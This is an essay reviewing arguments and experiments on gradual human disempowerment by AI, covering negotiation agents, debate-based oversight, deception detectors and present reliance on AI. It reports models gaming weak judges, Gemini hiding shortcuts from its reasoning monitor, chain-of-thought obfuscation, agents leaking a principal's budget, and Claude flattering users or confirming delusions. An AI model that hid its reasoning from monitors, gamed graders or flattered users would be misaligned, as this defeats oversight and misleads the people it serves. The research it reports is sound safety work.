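Another reader suggested an example in which two AI systems can ruin the world, given suitable numbers, even though each gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and only 0.1 to controlling resources. Suppose human values score 100 if both systems hold back, 50 if one grabs resources, and 0 if both do. Control scores 500 for each system if they behave alike. If only one grabs resources, control scores 1,000 for that system and 0 for the other.

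| | The other shows restraint | The other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| This system shows restraint | 90 + 50 = 140 | 45 + 0 = 45 |
| This system grabs | 45 + 100 = 145 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

Each system does better by grabbing, regardless of what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 140. The small weight on resources has this effect only because the amounts are large, much as rising capability outweighs a fixed alignment in Mohseni's model. The reader also noted that an AI that chose its actions by asking what its owner would approve of would not grab, since neither owner wants the result.

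### How fast savers overtake spenders

Critch worries more generally that those who want only to acquire more will outcompete those who want something else, such as good relationships with their children. In the extreme case, everyone who survives invests everything, and he doesn't think that is compatible with human existence.

Christiano thinks such competitors win "very, very slowly". He gave the example of a person who saves 95% in a world where the average is 99%. He said the person's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

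The exact figure depends on an assumption he didn't state. Suppose that all income comes from wealth, that everyone earns the same return, and that wealth therefore grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. While average wealth grows 10,000-fold, the person's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

Their share falls by about 31%. Christiano's figure of one half can be reached by assuming that people spend a fraction of everything they own in each period, not just of their income. The person then keeps 0.95/0.99 of their relative position in each period and loses half of it after about 17 periods. The economy would have to grow by about 73% per period to grow 10,000-fold in that time.

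Either way, the loss is small for so much growth. At 5% a year, an economy needs almost 190 years to grow 10,000-fold. But people who save much less lose far more. On the first assumption, someone who saved half their income would end up with about 1% of their original share. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the cost of a safe and decent life being a small part of people's income. He expects growth to make it small, much as growth can shrink the share people need in Mohseni's model. This helps people who own something when the growth starts, but not those who live on wages and lose them.

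Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from savers to spenders, and that wars transfer property even faster. He thought war and insecure property rights were the more obvious ways competition could do harm, and he wanted to discuss what treaties people or their AI would try to make.

Critch accepted that supporting people is only a small disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficient business develops inside A. It makes A more productive, so B allows a similar subculture to develop to keep up. Because their aims are simpler, the two subcultures work together better than A and B do, and they gradually take over both cultures.

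Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can invest their money too. This is the strategy-stealing argument again. He also doubted that, say, American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate against their own countries, because a firm that gave its methods to foreign rivals would lose business to them. Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but it sounds like an ordinary profitable deal that would benefit the owners on both sides.

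### Whether leaders would hear a warning and act on it

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in well before the end of Critch's story. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of over $40 trillion in 2021, and China had one of over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If AI is aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to its own users about their coming deaths, each government's advisers will tell its leaders that they are about to die along with everyone else. The leaders are few enough to strike a bargain, and far enough ahead of everyone else to accept much slower growth.

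Shulman allowed for exceptions. AI might let small firms or countries catch up with the great powers before those powers could stop them. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch doubted that the leaders would meet in time. In his story of the two cultures, each shift is too small to alarm anyone, and by the time A's leaders want to act, the subculture is too strong for them. He estimated at least a 10% chance that a race like this ends in human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

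They disagreed about whether an aligned AI would recognise the danger early enough to explain it, and whether the people it warned could then agree on what to do. Alignment helps much more with warning people than with getting them to agree. An AI that forecasts well and aims to keep its owner alive has good reason to warn them, but a leader who believes the warning may still refuse to slow down before the others do.

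Aligned AI might also help with the agreement. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, pointed out that people could ask it to work out how AI systems should cooperate. Someone else asked why several automated chief executives wouldn't each see the problem, propose a scheme to their boards and start negotiating with one another. In Critch's account, they fail to reach such a bargain, but he doesn't explain in any detail why. He thought they would succeed only after much more research on bargaining, while Shulman expected aligned AI to do that research once it was clever enough.

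#### Advisers who are bad at judging conflict

Another scenario in the discussion drops the assumption that the warning would be accurate. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI that is trying to do what they want. The systems are not very good at judging conflict, but nobody realises this. Each system commits itself to retaliating immediately if the other side does certain things. It believes this policy is safe and persuades its government of that. Something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. The governments could perhaps still take back control, but each fears that doing so during the war would mean defeat. The systems fight on until civilisation collapses, even though everyone did what seemed best for their own side at every step.

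Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI capable enough to be given control of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk of using them. The person who proposed the scenario was less sure. Leaders might see an AI outperform people in many other areas and wrongly assume it must be good at forecasting this risk too, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

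The leaders in this scenario need to know what their AI is bad at, even if they don't understand war better than it does. They have almost no track record from great-power war to judge by.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The production web scenario starts with competition between firms, while Kulveit and colleagues' *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) starts with the reasons institutions have served people. These include voting and law, but also the need of companies, governments and cultures for human labour and thought. If AI supplies both, that need disappears, even if nobody intends it to.

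People could lose influence over their government if it no longer relied on taxing their wages. Suppose that taxes on wages supply 60 of every 100 dollars a government spends. A strike that halves wages costs it 30 dollars, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If AI profits supply nearly everything and wages only 2 dollars, the same strike costs it 1 dollar. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. AI would also give it unprecedented influence over what they believe, which could make it harder for them to organise. Similarly, a cultural movement that persuades its followers to stop working or eating does not usually last, but it could if machines did the work and spread the message.

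These changes can reinforce one another. Companies with more money can shape public opinion, for instance, and favorable opinion helps them make more money. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent permanent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* offers even less hope for a general ban. If countries can't agree to pause the development of AI, they will find it much harder to agree not to use it, since every firm and person gains by using it.

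#### Asking the AI what will happen

In the most direct reply, a critic argued that the danger would not be existential if each person's AI were aligned to that person. Before the people in charge of a company or government change how it works, they can ask their AI how the change will affect them. If it predicts that they will lose all control, they will choose something else. This works even if they aren't public-spirited and don't agree with one another, because shareholders and officials want to keep power for themselves. On this view, handing decisions to AI is harmless as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits.

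Kulveit answered that leaders are less free than this suggests. A prime minister or chief executive serves the institution in return for money, status and some of its power, and usually comes to believe sincerely in what it needs. He also said that nobody seriously tries to align today's AI to individuals. He imagined a person asking an AI adviser about the problem. The AI agrees that people are losing power and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. But it can't help with that because other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it offers mental health advice instead. The example doesn't refute the critic, because this adviser isn't fully on its user's side, but it does raise doubts about whether people like Alice will be able to get one that is.

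#### The group that insists on staying in charge

A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument offered a simple model. Two groups of people compete with the help of AI, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The people in group B ask for the same but require that they stay in charge. Group A wins because its AI has fewer constraints, but by then its people are not in charge either.

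The critic replied with the strategy-stealing argument, that B's AI could seek power just as A's does and still answer to its people, at a tiny extra cost. Feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output today and would take a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant objected that living as well as people do now takes nearly all of today's output, though that share too would shrink with growth.

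B's chances are worse if it doesn't yet have aligned AI. The critic supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value equally likely, and delays for a month to make its AI safe. B then has a one in three chance of staying ahead, because it needs a lead of more than a month. If its safety work has an even chance of succeeding, B wins with its people in control only one time in six, compared with one in two if it had started with aligned AI. The critic counted this as a danger from misalignment, and as a setback that B suffers only once.

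The model's defender expected the loss to recur. Even an aligned AI isn't safe to trust without strong evidence, which takes substantial resources to gather. Groups willing to accept that their AI seems fine could keep moving ahead of those that check. A group that loses 3% of its relative position once still has 97% of it, but one that loses 3% every year for 50 years has only 22%. The total loss therefore depends on whether people have to keep checking their AI or can at some point establish that it is trustworthy and stop.

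*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related point that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can produce bad outcomes once it interacts with human institutions. The two systems that both grab resources are an example of the first possibility, except that each had a small aim of its own. If neither had one, the harm would have to come from their owners' conflicting wishes.

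### If people still own everything

Tom Davidson is more sympathetic but still critical in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power rather than with everyone losing it.

Davidson says people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to those owners. If it does earn wages, people can make more AI until its pay barely covers the cost of running it, so it can't save. If AI still earned a lot, people could tax it at more than half. Wealthy people would also influence which books, films and AI companions succeed, as customers. He finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power, since truthful and very capable AI could warn them and help them reach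 agreements.

In reply, Kulveit pointed out that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces the rules. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and the organisations it descends from were already collecting customs in about the 13th century. The king had considerable control over the money then, but has almost none now. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power slowly and subtly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and after the French Revolution later kings had every reason to give way peacefully. The history does show that a title can outlast its power, but the kings knew what they were losing, so they are a poor model for a loss that nobody notices.

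Owning assets may also protect people less than earning wages does. One defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their AI advisers were. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Critics answered that limits on investment apply to AI at least as much as to people, so the gains would go to the humans who are allowed to invest. That offers little reassurance to everyone else, since Alice, who owns a firm, might keep her influence while most of her neighbours lost theirs.

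Davidson and Kulveit disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agreed that AI would prevent the problem if it did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He didn't think AI would prevent it by doing what its developer wants and resolving conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. His main example is government AI. If it is loyal to the state as such, officials end up approving whatever it proposes, and no human has real power. If it is loyal to the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals.

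#### When people don't want the warning

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest case for humanity being disempowered even if alignment is solved. In his version, developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Companies persuade themselves that their products are honest, so even their own staff lack a reliable adviser. Some people do want the truth, and they can keep their share of the world's wealth by having their AI invest for them. But that share may be less than 1%, and they would be outvoted if humanity voted on how to use the stars.

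Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Developers need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and he thought this honesty might well carry over to questions customers can't check.

If Alice asks for cheerful monthly summaries, an AI that sticks to her requests will write them. An AI guided by what she would want on reflection would tell her about a serious threat anyway, but she might then switch to a competitor's product that doesn't upset her.

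### What a scenario can establish

One critic found Kulveit and colleagues' argument too abstract. He asked for a simple caricature of a story in which every step is plausible and AI ends up in control, rather than shareholders or a dictator. He compared such a story to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that at least one example of something exists.

A good scenario can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, and careful readers can then find which assumptions the outcome depends on. Critch's readers found that his original story works only if firms are misaligned, and his revised version only if boards can't reach an agreement even with excellent advice. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) examines several gradual scenarios in the same way and finds that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. In one, AI comes to run society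 and people never challenge it.

Scenarios are a poor guide to how likely an outcome is. If a story has eight steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 17% chance, even though no single step looks doubtful. A single scenario can also make an ending seem too unlikely, as Critch's comparison with the walk to the restaurant suggests. If ten independent routes lead to the same ending and each has a 2% chance, the ending has an 18% chance, and disproving one route barely lowers it. The real routes surely aren't independent, because a treaty between governments, or AI that gave clear warnings, would block many of them at once.

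One participant in the 2025 discussion put the chance of gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at around 40%, while others who had read the same paper thought that complete disempowerment needed something else to go badly wrong first. More scenarios are unlikely to settle this disagreement. But researchers can separately test some of the claims about human behavior that the scenarios rely on, such as that owners stop checking an AI that has served them well, or that customers choose the adviser that flatters them.

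## Experiments with AI that acts for or advises less informed people

If the strategy-stealing argument is right, Alice can leave bargaining to her AI as long as it is as capable as the other side's AI. Researchers can test a small version of this claim by letting AI agents trade for people and comparing the terms each person gets.

### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on the company's messaging system. No human could approve a deal or step in. Each person had $100 to spend, and the employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards.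 The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market with the same people and goods, for four in total. In two of the markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know about this difference.

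People with the weaker agent completed about two fewer deals on average and got worse prices. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

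#### Whether people noticed

Before revealing which model had acted for whom, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked what they thought. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

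A split of 17 to 11 could easily come from guessing, but with so few people it's also consistent with three quarters of users preferring the better agent. People were ranking the items they got as well as the prices, so someone might reasonably prefer the market where they happened to get a nicer lamp. They could also compare four outcomes side by side, while Alice, like any ordinary customer, sees only the contracts her AI actually signs.

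Anthropic could measure the gap because it had both models trade the same goods. Alice could pay someone to run a similar test by giving a sample of her negotiations to several AI systems and comparing the results. She might then discover that her agent was weak, even if she didn't understand the contracts. So even if people don't notice a bad agent on their own, they may be able to identify one through such tests.

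The experiment had no market in which people haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether they gained or lost by delegating. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and had little reason to cheat. The agents had little information about the people they served, and one bought a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

#### What an owner can do by giving better instructions

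The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions participants gave their agents. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether their goods sold or to what they paid as buyers. Their goods did sell for about $6 more, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place.

Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's characteristics and the way they prompted their agents affected the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites the same study as showing that results still vary a lot with who is delegating. It is therefore unclear how much a person's own bargaining skill matters once an AI negotiates for them. If it matters little, an owner who understands her market would have less of an advantage over one who doesn't, and both would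 depend more on which AI they could afford.

#### Stronger and weaker agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of agents without any human owners. They had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They told both sides the retail price, but told only the seller the wholesale cost. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, with five budgets for the buyer.

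To estimate how much people lose by using a weak agent, the researchers compared three weaker models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed successfully.

| Who has the weaker agent | Change from two strong agents |
|---|---|
| The buyer | Pays 1 to 2% more |
| The seller | Receives 7 to 14% less |

These are percentages of the price, so the effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. If a product costs $80 wholesale and two strong agents would settle on $100, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the figures, and the results may not apply to pumps or groceries.

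Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases overall, GPT-3.5 in about 6%, and most of the stronger models in less than 3%. Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, though it had been told not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure.

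More generally, agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. If Alice tells her AI that she can afford a lot, she may get worse terms even though she also told it to get the lowest price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a proposed test of agents that negotiate for individuals, focuses on such disclosures. It notes that someone who delegates a refund dispute gives the agent private information as well as the authority to make a deal, and that American agency law requires an agent to keep that information confidential. An agent that carelessly reveals Alice's budget may still be trying to serve her, but she loses as much as if it had revealed it deliberately.

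All of these models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current agents would do. The gap between agents is more likely to last, because it depends on their relative ability. Among six sizes of Qwen model, the larger ones got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

#### When small losses add up

Even a 2% overpayment could matter over a long period. Suppose Alice's firm and a rival would each spend $90 to make every $100 of sales, but Alice's weaker agent pays 2% more for everything it buys. Her profit falls from $10 to $8.20. If both firms reinvest all their profits, and the rival grows 10% a year while Alice's firm grows 8.2%, hers will be 28% smaller than the rival's after 20 years and 56% smaller after 50.

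The experiments don't test this, because the agents' deals had no effect on later ones, and nobody could spend their gains on better AI or replace an agent that did badly. The gap may never grow if Alice can have her agent tested and replaced every year, but it could grow faster than in this calculation if the best AI is expensive and her rival can buy it with the profits from earlier deals. The results support the condition already in Taylor's and Christiano's arguments, that people need AI as capable as their competitors'. They also suggest that someone may have less capable AI than their competitors without realising it.

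### Judges who know less than the AI

To get a better agent, people need some way to tell which agent is better, and debate might help. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, often the wrong one.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, perhaps partly just because debaters quote the relevant evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when weak judges could see all the information. Alice is like the judges in both studies, because she lacks some facts and could also read all 3,000 contracts without knowing what they meant together.

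#### People judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

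| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser argues for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two advisers debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and from both kinds of voting are statistically significant, but the other two changes are not. The voting results come from regrouping people's individual answers, not from separate experiments.

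The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. People in that condition started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made everyone unsure would have raised their score by almost nine points. With about a hundred people per condition on average, a final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from 50%, or from the 48.8% scored by people who heard one adviser. Still, people moved towards the truth on average after a debate, but not after hearing a single adviser.

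People's more confident judgements were more likely to be correct. Of the judgements they were at least 85% confident in, 75% were correct, but these made up only 28% of all judgements. If Alice's evaluations were this reliable and she acted only on those she felt sure about, she would act on about a quarter of them and be wrong in a quarter of those cases. The debates were short and the judges were new to the subject, so she might do better with a month to question the debaters. But the AI would also have that month to learn which arguments persuade her, which might make her do worse.

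#### Panels of AI judges

Alice could let other AI systems judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy also fell for all three small open models, though significantly for only one.

The researchers also put AI judges in panels and instructed each to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. When all the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, discussion made them conform. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11% of the time and switched to it 28% of the time. Discussion raised the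 accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%.

This gives Alice some reason to use systems from several developers to look for flaws in a plan. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers created the disagreement by telling models what to believe. Real AI judges may share mistakes that nobody gave them deliberately, and discussion can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

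#### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version, one AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second AI says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. This is a fairer test than many earlier ones because neither AI has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic could show them, for example, an input on which a program failed or a case that a proposed pattern didn't fit.

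In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked far less with a critic involved, and summarised its objections instead of testing them. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these two causes or be sure that the rule holds elsewhere. They also found that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

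The distinction between testing a claim and taking someone's word for it also applies to people. If a critic tells Alice that 200 of her contracts end when she replaces her AI, she can have a lawyer check ten of them. If it tells her only that the plan is unwise, she still has to decide which AI to trust.

Weaker judges may do better with methods other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. For one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did about 6% better with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 to 4% worse. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreement reached step by step than to sort out sophisticated arguments. But cooperating advisers could agree on something false, especially if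 they shared a reason to.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes relying on persuasion as little as possible. A person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most about a one in a thousand chance of passing five of them. The person doesn't have to understand why the claim is true, but someone must be able to work out the checks' error rates, and it isn't obvious what checks would allow this for a claim like "you still control your firm".

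#### Training against a weak judge

If developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, the judge's mistakes do more damage, because the AI can learn to exploit them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies this with mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the verdicts against the right answers. When a weaker AI judged a model's work, the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors and got worse at mathematics. Adding a critic reduced the problem. The model exploited weaker judges sooner, though an extra round of debate could make up for this. The critic could also learn to fool the judge unless the researchers limited it.

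This is closer to Alice's long-run situation than a single debate is, since her AI might learn from thousands of her approvals. It suggests that a judge who is good enough today could become inadequate as the AI adapts to her, even if her judgement stays the same. The problem also gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the AI under oversight became stronger, although debate did best for a given gap in ability.

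Researchers could score all these judges because they already knew the right answers. Nobody can check today whether a plan will leave Alice in control ten years from now. If judges fail even when a critic can point to a program that crashes, they will probably do no better when the evidence is a vague shift in who depends on whom. Success on programs may not carry over to questions about control either, because the critic may have nothing so definite to point to. The most useful extension of these experiments would probably be to ask judges questions that take months to resolve and score their answers afterwards.

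### Whether models report what they know

Alice would need judges less if she could ask her AI and detect any false answers. People can't check the answers that matter most, so researchers study models that produce false statements about facts the researchers know.

Some deception detectors read a model's internal activity instead of its words. An earlier study reported that one such detector caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a replication attempt that uncovered an error in the code that set the detector's threshold. After the error was fixed, the detector caught 73% of deceptive answers.

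Even a detector like that could be useful. Suppose Alice's AI sends her 10,000 reports a year and lies in ten of them. The detector would flag about seven of the lies and 100 honest reports. Most of the alarms would be false, but she would have to investigate only about 107 reports instead of 10,000. This assumes that the detector works as well on her AI's lies as it did in the tests.

One reason for doubt is that researchers often get examples of lies by training models to make false statements. *Did you lie?* cites an argument that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If training a model to say that a bridge is safe also changes how it represents the bridge, its statement is a mistake, and there is no lie to detect. A model's written reasoning can help to establish what it believes, but only if the reasoning accurately reflects those beliefs.

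*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids some of this artificiality by using models that already withhold or misstate facts on certain subjects because of how their developers trained them. Asking the same model to classify its own response was the simplest way to detect false answers, and it worked well compared with other methods. Detectors that read the model's internal activity were an alternative that needed less compute. Training models to be honest in general, without training them to detect lies, improved detection for one Qwen model but not for a larger one.

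Encouragingly, a model can give a false answer and then identify it as false. But these models may do this only because nobody trained them to stand by their answers under questioning. A developer who rewarded an AI for appearing consistent could stop it from admitting that its answers were false.

#### The Gemini accident

Something similar happened by accident at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well.

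Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

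If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the written evidence of cheating fell by more than half.

This was one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released. In a comparable run, after Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

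Other developers have made similar mistakes, with less clear results. OpenAI accidentally let some of its graders see models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI's measure of how well people can monitor that reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Retraining one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake did not change the score. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident at the company. The damage may depend on what the graders penalise. Google's penalty directly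 targeted shortcuts, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning them.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when developers grade only its final answer. A model that learns to produce answers that look safe may start writing reasoning that looks safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer builds on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces both. The researchers propose two remedies that reduce the problem.

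These changes left no sign in the reasoning, so Alice could not detect them by reading it alone. Google found the hidden shortcuts by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. Alice could do the same with software or accounts, where someone can inspect the result. But if her AI wrote in its reasoning that a merger would leave her in control, she could not check that against the result until after the merger.

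## Evidence from present reliance on AI and on human experts

People already rely on AI for decisions that matter to them, and they have relied on doctors, officials and other experts for much longer. None of these cases involves AI as capable as Alice's. But the people in them had more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and researchers could sometimes measure what they lost.

### What users hand over to Claude

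In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead to what they call situational disempowerment, in which someone holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. This differs from losing influence over the world, since a prisoner may see his situation clearly and act on his values while a millionaire does neither.

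A small Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Its rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which isn't a demanding standard on such a short scale.

A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Severe cases of handing over value judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

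The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

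The problem was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. But the low figure for software is partly due to how the study defines disempowerment. The definition doesn't cover someone who accepts a thousand lines of code without understanding any of them, so the study doesn't measure how often people lose track of technical work. It is better evidence about whether Alice would let an AI decide what she wants for her town than about whether she would stop reading her contracts.

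Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the people sending feedback may have changed over that period. The ratings fit Davidson's worry that customers will choose AI that flatters them, but they could also reflect a sincere wish to let someone else decide. Either way, Alice's satisfaction with her AI is poor evidence that it is serving her well.

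### Doctors working without their AI

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. The lost skill matters only if they may have to manage without the tool.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in that position, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres started using AI to spot these growths in late 2021, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared those from the three months after it arrived with examinations from the three months before. The comparison covered more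 than 1,400 examinations, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025).

Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After the centres introduced it, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. That is 60 fewer patients in every thousand (95% confidence interval 16 to 105), according to the HMP Global Learning Network. Even after adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

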